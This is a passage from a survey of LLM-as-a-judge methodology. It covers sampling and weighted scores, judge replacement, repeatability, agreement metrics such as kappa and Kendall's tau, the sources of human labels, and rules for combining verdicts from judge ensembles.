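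When a provider does not reveal the probabilities, researchers can estimate the weighted mean by asking the judge many times at a high temperature and averaging the grades. According to *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), the original G-Eval did this with GPT-4, drawing 20 samples at temperature 1. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses the same procedure on a scale of 0 to 4. For answer X above, an average of 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.17, so it would usually fall between 3.9 and 4.3.

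A single sample at temperature 1 is much less precise. If researchers draw one grade each for X and Y, X wins 55% of the time, Y wins 17%, and they tie 28%. A paper that reports "G-Eval scores" could have used the exact probabilities or 20 samples, and one that reports a single grade could have used the most likely grade or a random draw.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely verdict with the weighted mean, using GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs of answers for which the human preference was known. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Its main advantage was producing fewer ties. With grades from 1 to 9, the most likely grade was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. In these pairs, the mean still favoured the right answer about 70% of the time.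 With 99 grades, GPT-4o's most likely grades still tied in 20% of pairs.

The weighted mean adds less if the judge explains its verdict first. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a written explanation made the probabilities more concentrated, because the explanation had largely determined the grade. With Llama-3.1-8B grading one answer at a time, the mean was right on 79.3% of pairs without an explanation and 72.7% with one. For GPT-4o the difference was only 0.6 points. When the small models chose directly between two answers, they usually did better with an explanation.

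An explanation also makes the probabilities depend on what the judge wrote. Suppose half of a judge's possible explanations notice an error and lead to a 2, while the other half miss it and lead to a 5. The judge's expected grade is 3.5, but after any one explanation, most of the probability will be on either 2 or 5. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for judging image and video captions with GPT-4o, averages over explanations in its formula but uses only one in practice, because the score varied little between explanations in its tests.

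Even the weighted mean discards information. A judge that assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 1 and 0.5 to a score of 3 has a mean of 2, the same as a judge that is certain of a 2. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the full distributions of several judges before computing a score.

Researchers also need a rule for replies without a usable grade. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. If their program could not read a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for the first answer. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, but a fifth of its replies are unreadable and the first answer is better in half of the pairs. This rule would lower its measured accuracy to 82%. In the study, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. The researchers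 had not kept the raw replies, so they could not tell how much of the rise came from the debate and how much from unreadable first replies.

### When the judge model changes

Benchmark maintainers may have to replace their judge because the provider withdraws it or a better model appears. Yang and colleagues tested whether larger or newer judges are more accurate. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, on four datasets with known labels.

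No judge was best on every dataset. The smallest increase in model size brought the clearest gain: accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading response pairs, rose from 46% with the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 62% with the 4-billion-parameter version. Larger versions brought smaller gains, and on two of the datasets the largest version scored lower than the smallest. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the pairwise datasets, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

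Replacing one MiniMax release with another may still change a benchmark's scores. Two judges that are each right on 80% of pairs can disagree on as many as 40% of them, and their mistakes can favour different systems.

It is also hard to predict the direction of a change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on almost 15,000 judge calls, concludes that a newer judge may be either stricter or more lenient than the old one. It recommends giving both judges a fixed set of answers from the same field before the new judge scores anything important. What to do next depends on how the scores differ. Suppose the old judge gave three answers a 6, a 7 and an 8:

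- If the new judge gives them a 5, a 6 and a 7, the order is the same, and maintainers can convert the scores.
- If it gives them a 7, a 6 and an 8, two answers have changed places. No single conversion can fix this, so maintainers have to grade the old answers again.
- If it gives all three an 8, it no longer distinguishes between them, and maintainers should not publish its scores.

The maintainers can regrade old answers only if they kept them. When Artificial Analysis replaced the judges on three of its tests in August 2026, it published new index scores for models already listed. A reader who compared one of these scores with a competitor's score from July could have mistaken part of the gap for a difference in quality.

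A judge sometimes changes without an announcement, and a company that uses it to monitor a chatbot may see scores drop and look for a fault in the chatbot. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitates such a change by keeping the same judge model but adding instructions to reserve the top grade for flawless work and to choose the lower of two adjacent grades when in doubt. If a judge had previously split evenly between two adjacent grades on 30% of answers, the second instruction alone would lower its average by 0.15 points. Grading a fixed set of old answers at regular intervals would reveal the change, because those answers can't have become worse.

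### Repeated calls to the same judge

Scores can change even if nobody changes the judge. A common cause is that researchers do not set the temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute called its judge without a temperature setting, so the provider used its default of 1.0. On some borderline answers, up to half of 20 identical runs disagreed with the rest about whether the answer passed.

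Setting the temperature to 0 helps make a judge's verdicts repeatable, but some newer models do not allow it. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes the same about GPT-5. Where the setting is available, it does not guarantee identical verdicts. When Tamba forced the judge to pick the most likely word every time, one or two of seven borderline answers still received different verdicts.

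The remaining variation differs between models. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam three times at temperature 0. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between a model's own runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Agreement between the three models was lower, at 0.76 to 0.82, so grades varied more between models than between runs of the same model.

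In Yagubyan's study, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell at temperature 0 from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining differences to variation on the provider's side, such as rounding differences. But if this test shuffled the order of the answers, as the main experiment did, a judge that favours the first answer would change its verdict even if it always gave the same verdict for a given order.

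Judges' verdicts vary mostly on difficult items. Yagubyan's judges departed from their majority verdict in 2.9% of calls on 14 of the questions and in 23.6% on the other 15. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a small Qwen3 judge had an inconsistency score of about 0.13 on easy pairs and 0.38 on hard pairs. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed either score.

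*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running the judge at least five times and reporting both the share of items on which the verdict ever changed and how often it changed on those items. The number of items with changed verdicts varied about 40-fold across the judges it tested, but on those items every judge departed from its usual verdict about 34% to 40% of the time.

The number of calls needed for a stable majority also depends on how consistently the judge answers the item. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 calls matched the majority of all 50 calls 95% of the time on average. Three calls were enough for the easy questions, but even 50 were not always enough for the hard ones. If a judge picks the same answer in 90% of independent calls, a majority of three will pick it 97% of the time. At 60%, a majority of 11 will pick it 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65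 calls. A stable majority can still be wrong. Yagubyan compared majorities with the judge's own verdicts, not with human labels.

Random variation can also make prompt wording look more important than it is. Yagubyan gave two differently worded prompts with the same meaning to two judges, on ten questions each. In 5 of the 20 cases, the majority verdict changed with the wording. But each majority came from only 20 calls, and if a judge has no real preference between two answers, two such majorities will often differ even with the same prompt. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of cases where the verdict changes also runs from about 9% to 49%.

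A judge can be inconsistent on individual items and still give a stable average. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each. On conversations from MT-Bench, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61% of cases. When the same model checked whether summaries were faithful to their sources, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. Turning off random sampling made the verdicts repeatable but did not improve balanced accuracy, which was 79.2%.

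Rankings can also be stable if the items differ enough. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses whose sycophancy was low, medium or high, scoring each response five times at each of three temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 to 1.01, but the correlation between mean scores and true levels stayed at about 0.88. Averaging five scores removed much of the noise, and the three levels were easy to tell apart. The result may not hold for chatbots of similar quality.

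### Why studies disagree about reliability

Vaugrante and Hagendorff describe LLM judges as broadly reliable, while Yagubyan concludes that a single verdict is often too noisy to trust. Much of the disagreement comes from the items they chose. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges a reference answer, and all the judge designs agreed on 72% of the answers. Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers without a reference, and the two judges preferred the same answer in 22 of 29 cases (76%).

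The two studies' results are similar on difficult items. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, replacing the judge model changed 4.1% of all verdicts on average, but 36.5% of verdicts on the 47 contested answers. Those answers made up 8% of the benchmark, whereas about half of Yagubyan's questions were hard. If half of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's answers had been contested, replacing the judge model would have changed about 20% of verdicts, close to the 24% on which Yagubyan's judges disagreed. The comparison is rough because the two studies define difficult items differently. Yagubyan also used two small, older OpenAI models, which may be less consistent than Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges.

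Whether a judge scores answers separately or compares them in pairs can also change the result. Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Pointwise judging would therefore show the answers as about equally good, while pairwise judging can turn the same small difference into a clear winner, and pick a different winner on the next call.

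The studies also measure different things. Vaugrante and Hagendorff mostly report averages over hundreds of items, while Yagubyan reports how often individual verdicts change. Yagubyan estimates that a benchmark of 100 such pairs would contain about 14 "incorrect" verdicts per run, meaning only that they differ from the judge's usual verdict. These changes do not all favour the same system. If there are no ties and the calls are independent, a system's win rate would have a standard deviation between runs of at most 3.4 points on these 100 pairs, and at most 1.1 points on 1,000 pairs.

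## Agreement with human labels and how it is measured

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on the same items. They may report the result as percent agreement, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or a correlation, and the choice of metric can change which of two judges looks better.

Suppose people mark 90 of 100 answers as correct. Judge A accepts all 100 answers, so it agrees with people on 90. Judge B accepts 80 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 8 of the 10 incorrect ones, so it agrees with people on 88. Judge A has the higher agreement, although it does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

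### Agreement and chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. It ignores how common each label is, so a judge can do well by always giving the most common one. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement we would expect if the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with the human labels:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

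In the example, people accept 90% of the answers and Judge B accepts 82%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 73.8% of answers (0.90 × 0.82) and both reject 1.8% (0.10 × 0.18). Chance agreement is therefore 75.6%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.756) ÷ (1 − 0.756), or about 0.51. For Judge A, chance agreement is 90%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also works with more than two raters, with missing labels, and with rating scales where a one-point difference should count less than a four-point difference. Neither kappa nor alpha shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

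| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.51 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Share of answers accepted (people: 90%) | 100% | 82% |

Kappa can be very low even when two raters usually agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated the form of legal summaries. They gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the ratings fell into one category, so the agreement expected by chance was about as high as the observed agreement.

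Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses it because most documents in a search collection are irrelevant to a given query, and this imbalance pushes kappa towards zero. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 uses a different model of chance and is not a corrected version of kappa. AC1 and percent agreement both rank Judge A first in the example above.

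A judge's kappa can change with the share of correct answers in the set, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Judge B has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 80%. On a set in which half of the answers were correct, those rates would give a kappa of 0.69 instead of 0.51.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes an extreme case in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. RewardBench's standard loading code always puts that answer first, so the correct label is always "first" and kappa is 0 for every judge, however accurate. After the researchers randomised the order, their judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

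### Correlation of scores and rankings

For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. Neither changes if a judge marks every score too low by the same amount. If people give five essays a 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the judge gives them a 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, both correlations are 1, but no score matches. With a pass mark of 6, people would pass four essays and the judge only two. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, therefore also reports the average size of the judge's errors and its kappa on pass-or-fail decisions.

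*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a high correlation with human scores is enough to show that a judge agrees with people. Three people and 54 judge models scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, and 36 of the models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The paper then compared the kappa between each model and the individual raters with the kappa between the raters themselves, which averaged 0.801. Only 27 models agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, or better.

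Han and colleagues show how far correlation and kappa can diverge by describing a hypothetical judge with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45. Among the real models, the same five had the highest correlations and the highest kappas. Correlation was therefore a reasonable guide to the best judges in this study, but not to which judges were good enough. The cut-off is also uncertain because its width comes from the differences between only three pairs of human raters.

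Researchers who mainly want to rank systems may compare the judge's ranking with a human ranking, often using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It does not measure agreement on individual verdicts or on the size of the gaps between systems.

In Han and Kim's study of nine chatbots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of 0.30 with individual human votes but a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking. It put two of the 36 system pairs in the wrong order. A judge can disagree with many votes and still rank systems well if its disagreements do not favour particular systems. Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.20 and a tau of 0.67, with six pairs in the wrong order.

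*NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian legal documents, follows a convention that treats rankings with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.9 as equivalent and those below 0.8 as noticeably different. With nine systems, one reversed pair gives a tau of 0.94 and two give 0.89, so whether a judge meets the 0.9 threshold can depend on a single pair.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly reliable but not a valid measure of quality, because its verdicts don't depend on how good the answers are.

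Norman and colleagues tested 21 models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences; JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench. They used three protocols. One compared a single verdict per item with the label, another repeated each item three to five times in both orders, and the third measured whether judges favoured a position or longer answers.

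Two judges were highly consistent but biased toward one answer position. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts in every run. But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose one position about 63% of the time. Rerunning these judges would not reveal the bias, because their verdicts would barely change.

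The judges' ranks also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Part of the drop means little, because the 21 kappas on MT-Bench were all between 0.38 and 0.51. With about 2,400 comparisons, each has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so many judges with neighbouring ranks can't be reliably separated. The kappas differed much more on JudgeBench, where Llama's was 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.88. A judge can therefore match human preferences about as well as its competitors and still be much worse at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so the results may differ for judges that reason before they answer.

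The paper also reports that percent agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. It attributes this to chance agreement, which explains only part of the gap. The percent agreement figures leave out items that people labelled as ties, while kappa appears to include them. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. If chance agreement is one third, as the paper assumes, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to an agreement of 67%, so about half of this judge's 34-point gap probably comes from the treatment of ties.

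Some researchers measure judges with statistics from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that these statistics can describe the answers rather than the judge. One of them, KR-20, is high when answers that meet one item on a checklist also tend to meet the others. Zhu constructed short science answers for which the correct verdicts were known, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 check them against lists of ten claims. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore also have scored about 0.52, so this value does not show how reliable the judge is.

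Zhu acknowledges that the near-perfect match is partly a coincidence, but a simulation supports the same conclusion. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative, because it showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

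Another statistic, the dependability index, can be mistaken for the probability that a pass or fail decision is right. With a pass mark of six claims out of ten, the index was 0.52, but 90% of the judge's decisions were right. Even the correct verdicts had an index of only 0.54. According to Zhu, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes a related mistake when it concludes from a reliability under 0.7 that the model is unfit for judging. Varying the judge's prompt, as that study does, reveals something about the judge, but the study's reliability figure also depends on how much the scored samples differ.

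### Whose labels count

A judge's measured agreement with humans can vary greatly depending on who supplied the labels. SummEval is a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated separately. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had Qwen2.5-32B rate the same summaries. Depending on the criterion, its ratings had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

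Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings correlated with the crowdworkers' as weakly as the judge's did, so the judge was not unusually bad at predicting them. But the crowdworkers' ratings barely depended on which system had written a summary, so they would be of little use for comparing systems. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second, so the groups differed in procedure as well as expertise.

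People within one group disagree too. Researchers often combine their ratings into one label, such as the median, and compare the judge with that label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that this can make a judge look better than a person. Six people had rated how well 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for a change. On half of the messages, their ratings differed by at least two points on a scale of 0 to 4.

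On these contested messages, GPT-4's ratings had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human rating, while the human raters had an alpha of 0.40 with each other. This comparison favors GPT-4, because a median evens out individual quirks and so is easier to match than one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, the human alpha rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

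Selecting items on which human raters disagree can also make a judge look better than people when it is not. On code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to do better than people on such items. When He and colleagues put one of the three human raters in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, that rater appeared to lead the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead in the same test was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. Almost any outsider will look better in this test because the items are selected for disagreement between the other two raters. Over all items, the judges did worse than the human baseline in all nine comparisons, although not every difference was significant.

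A person and an LLM judge can disagree without either being wrong when more than one label is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such items in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. For example, a person and a judge may both think that a comment could count as toxic or not. If they have to choose, the person may say "yes" and the judge "no", which counts as a disagreement in the validation even though they read the comment the same way. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every label they consider reasonable. In a test with five commercial models, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by their method.

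The rule for combining labels affects the error rate even with only two annotators. *Tiny Moves* (2026) counts an error only if both annotators flag it. If each annotator flags 20% of the items and they overlap on half of those, the error rate is 10% under this rule but would be 30% if one annotator's flag were enough.

How ties are counted also affects measured agreement. Han and Kim excluded human votes for a tie, but they recorded a tie for the judge if its two verdicts on a pair conflicted or either was a tie, and counted each one as a disagreement. GPT-6 Luna tied on 22% of pairs, so it could match at most 78% of the votes. This method lowers a judge's score even when two answers are equally good and a tie may be the best verdict.

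Human evaluations sometimes contradict each other. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, examined three published evaluations, each of which two other teams had repeated. In each case, one repetition supported the original and the other contradicted it. Huidrom and Belz then gave the same tasks to groups of LLM judges. For summaries of meetings, the average scores from nine groups correlated with the original ratings at 0.89 to 0.97, but with the contradicting repetition at only −0.15 to 0.06. They conclude that the repetition that agreed with the LLM scores is more likely to be right, and suspect a coding error in the other.

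This is a good reason to check the contradicting data for errors, but it is weak evidence that the raters were wrong. The models may share a preference with one group of people, as the SummEval results illustrate. The correlations also cover only three to seven sources of text. For the meeting summaries, one of the seven sources was human-written text, which scored far above the six systems in the original study. Without it, the correlations between the original ratings and the nine groups of models fall to between 0.21 and 0.57, although all nine still put the same system first.

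### When two validation figures are comparable

Suppose one paper reports that its judge has a kappa of 0.70 with human labels, and another reports 0.60. The first judge is not necessarily better. For the figures to be comparable, the two validations need to share:

- the same measure, including the weights for near misses and the treatment of ties and unreadable replies;
- the same items, or items with a similar mix of labels and similar difficulty;
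- labels from similar people with the same instructions, combined by the same rule;
- the same task and criterion.

An overall agreement figure can hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models assess replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Bavaresco (2025) tested models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of more than 70,000 items with human judgments, and found that their agreement with people varied between tasks and within them. The paper recommends validating a judge on labels for the task it will be used on. The validation also has to use the same judge configuration as the published scores, since a new prompt or scale can change the verdicts.

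Medians from literature reviews can be hard to compare with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10. With two equally common labels, 83% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.66, so the two medians probably describe different studies or different sets of labels.

When two papers test their judges on different items, the agreement between people on each set helps interpret the judges' kappas. A judge's kappa of 0.60 is close to the human level if people reach 0.62 with each other, but well below it if they reach 0.90. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports the judge's percent agreement and kappa with confidence intervals, alongside the ten kappas between pairs of its five annotators. Validation sets are often small, which makes these intervals wide. With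 100 items and two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.76, which would include a kappa of 0.70 reported in another paper.

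## Ensembles of judges

Researchers also call an ensemble of judges a jury, a panel or a committee, but these words do not indicate where the verdicts come from. A "jury of five" can be five calls to the same model or five models from different companies.

### Where the verdicts come from

In repeated judging, one model grades the same answer several times. Yang and colleagues call this a homogeneous jury. They took the majority of several verdicts from the same judge at a temperature of 0.7. With the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar, the set of misleading answer pairs, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Repeated calls cancel out random variation, but a judge that picks the misleading answer once will usually pick it again. Judging a pair once in each order is also a form of repeated judging, except that the order of the answers changes between calls.

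Researchers can instead keep the model and vary the prompt or the rating scale. This helps if an error comes from a particular wording or scale. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity task, averaging a judge's ratings over three scales reduced the gap between its mean rating and the human mean by 25.2%. Without the scale from −3 to 3, which had caused errors in many judges' ratings, the reduction was only 4.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from diluting that scale's errors.

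A panel consists of different models, which usually grade each item separately. Models that take turns, as on AA-Briefcase, do not form an ensemble, even if a paper calls them a panel.

In some ensembles, the judges discuss an item before they vote. Liu and colleagues distinguish these debates from juries, whose members do not exchange arguments. When Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B debate the stronger GLM-5.1 for up to three rounds, accuracy on LLMBar rose 24 points to 89.7% between the first round and the final verdict, but GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0%. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, debating made the results worse. The most accurate debate was right on 87.0% of items, while one of its models, Qwen3-4B, was right on 87.8% alone.

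*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Jury-on-Demand, a method that chooses judges for each item from a pool of ten models. The researchers marked a model's score as good if it was close enough to the human score. They then trained a predictor for each model, which estimates from a text's length, readability and topic whether that model's score will be good. For a new item, the method selects the models with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The number of judges was fixed for each task, at three for checking whether answers were faithful to their source documents and seven for checking whether summaries were complete.

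On the faithfulness task, Jury-on-Demand's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with the human scores, compared with 0.58 for the plain average of all ten models and 0.63 for the best single model. A fixed jury with weights fitted to human scores reached 0.65. Most of the improvement over the plain average therefore came from weighting the judges, and choosing them item by item added 0.03.

Choosing judges this way can complicate comparisons between systems. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave too many long answers the top grade, so the program rarely selected it to grade them. This makes the scores more accurate, but it also means that a system that writes long answers and one that writes short answers get different judges. Comparing their scores is fair only if both groups of judges are equally strict.

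### How PoLL works

Later studies of panels often refer to PoLL (Panel of LLM evaluators). *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a cheaper and less biased alternative to a single large judge, which at the time was usually GPT-4. The panel's three members were small models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

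For questions with a known answer, each panel member received the question, a reference answer, a few graded examples and the answer to be graded. Each member then marked the answer "correct" or "incorrect" without seeing the other members' verdicts, and the verdict with the most votes became the panel's verdict.

For open-ended requests, the researchers used 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each of the three judges compared a model's answer with GPT-4's and gave a verdict on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the verdicts instead of taking a majority vote, because three judges choosing among five options often don't reach a majority.

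PoLL has two combination rules, so a paper that says only that it "used PoLL" doesn't specify which one it applied. Verga and colleagues call the voting rule "max voting", by which they appear to mean a majority vote. Someone who took the name literally could program it to return the highest verdict, so that one "correct" would outweigh two "incorrect" votes.

Cost was a large part of the appeal. At the time, the three members together cost $1.25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read) and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo.

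### Combining the verdicts

The combination rule can decide which answer wins. Suppose three judges score answers X and Y from 1 to 10:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7.0 | 6 |
| Answer Y | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6.3 | 7 |

X wins on the mean, because Judge A scores it four points higher than Y, while the other two judges score Y only one point higher. Y wins on the median, and also by majority vote if each judge votes for the answer it scored higher. If the rule requires unanimity, there is no winner.

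Researchers may also weight the judges by their estimated accuracy, but they still have to decide whether to combine scores or votes. If Judge A has a weight of 0.4 and the others have 0.3 each, X has the higher weighted mean score, 7.2 to 6.2, but Y wins the weighted vote, 0.6 to 0.4.

Which rule is better depends on why Judge A disagrees. If it noticed a serious error in Y that the others missed, the mean reflects that information and the median largely ignores it. If Judge A malfunctioned, the median is safer. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, studies judges that fail in various ways, for example by refusing to grade for safety reasons. It shows that a single failed judge can bias the standard pooled score without limit, and proposes a more robust way to combine scores. A scale of 1 to 10 limits the bias, but one of three judges can still shift the mean by up to 3 points, which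 is more than the 0.7-point gap between X and Y in the example.

With an even number of judges, "median" needs a definition too. If four judges score an answer 4, 6, 7 and 9, the lower median is 6, the upper median is 7, and the usual median, halfway between them, is 6.5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports results for both the lower and upper median of its four-judge juries.

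For verdicts of correct or incorrect, the rule determines how strict the ensemble is. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, their errors are independent, and 60% of a system's answers are correct. The formula for the expected judged rate then gives:

| Rule for accepting an answer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected judged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 0.90 | 0.70 | 66% |
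| At least one of three accepts | 0.999 | 0.34 | 86% |
| At least two of three accept | 0.97 | 0.78 | 67% |
| All three accept | 0.73 | 0.97 | 45% |

A strict acceptance rule makes sense when accepting a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses committees that accept a model-written database query only if every judge approves it. Such committees also reject many good queries, so the share they accept is a poor estimate of the share that work.

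*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules on the same 14 judges. The judges assessed feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid.

For each rule, Jain and colleagues estimated the share of valid feedback from each of the six models and reported the largest error. When they required at least 8 of the 14 judges to accept, the largest error was 14.8 percentage points. Much of it came from missing verdicts, which have the same effect as rejections under this rule. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or did not match the required format. After the researchers recovered most of these, the largest error fell to 4.8 points with the same judges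 and rule.

The best voting rule rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it, which reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. When every judge gives a verdict, this is the same as requiring at least 11 acceptances, but the two rules treat missing verdicts differently. If nine judges accept, one rejects and four give no readable verdict, the first rule accepts the feedback and the second rejects it.

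The error was small even though the ensemble accepted 69% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the ensemble's wrongful rejections of valid feedback largely offset these mistakes. If its error rates stayed the same, the ensemble would accept about 82% of the feedback from a model whose feedback was valid half the time. Jain and colleagues also needed the human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold, and another task could require a different one.

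### Correlated errors and effective votes

The case for large panels goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote would be right 90% of the time with three judges and 98% with nine. But if all nine always made the same mistakes, their majority vote would still be right only 80% of the time.

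Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent real judges are. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On the third dataset, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two hypotheses. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The sample from each dataset had 1,000 items, with equal shares of low, medium and high disagreement between people.

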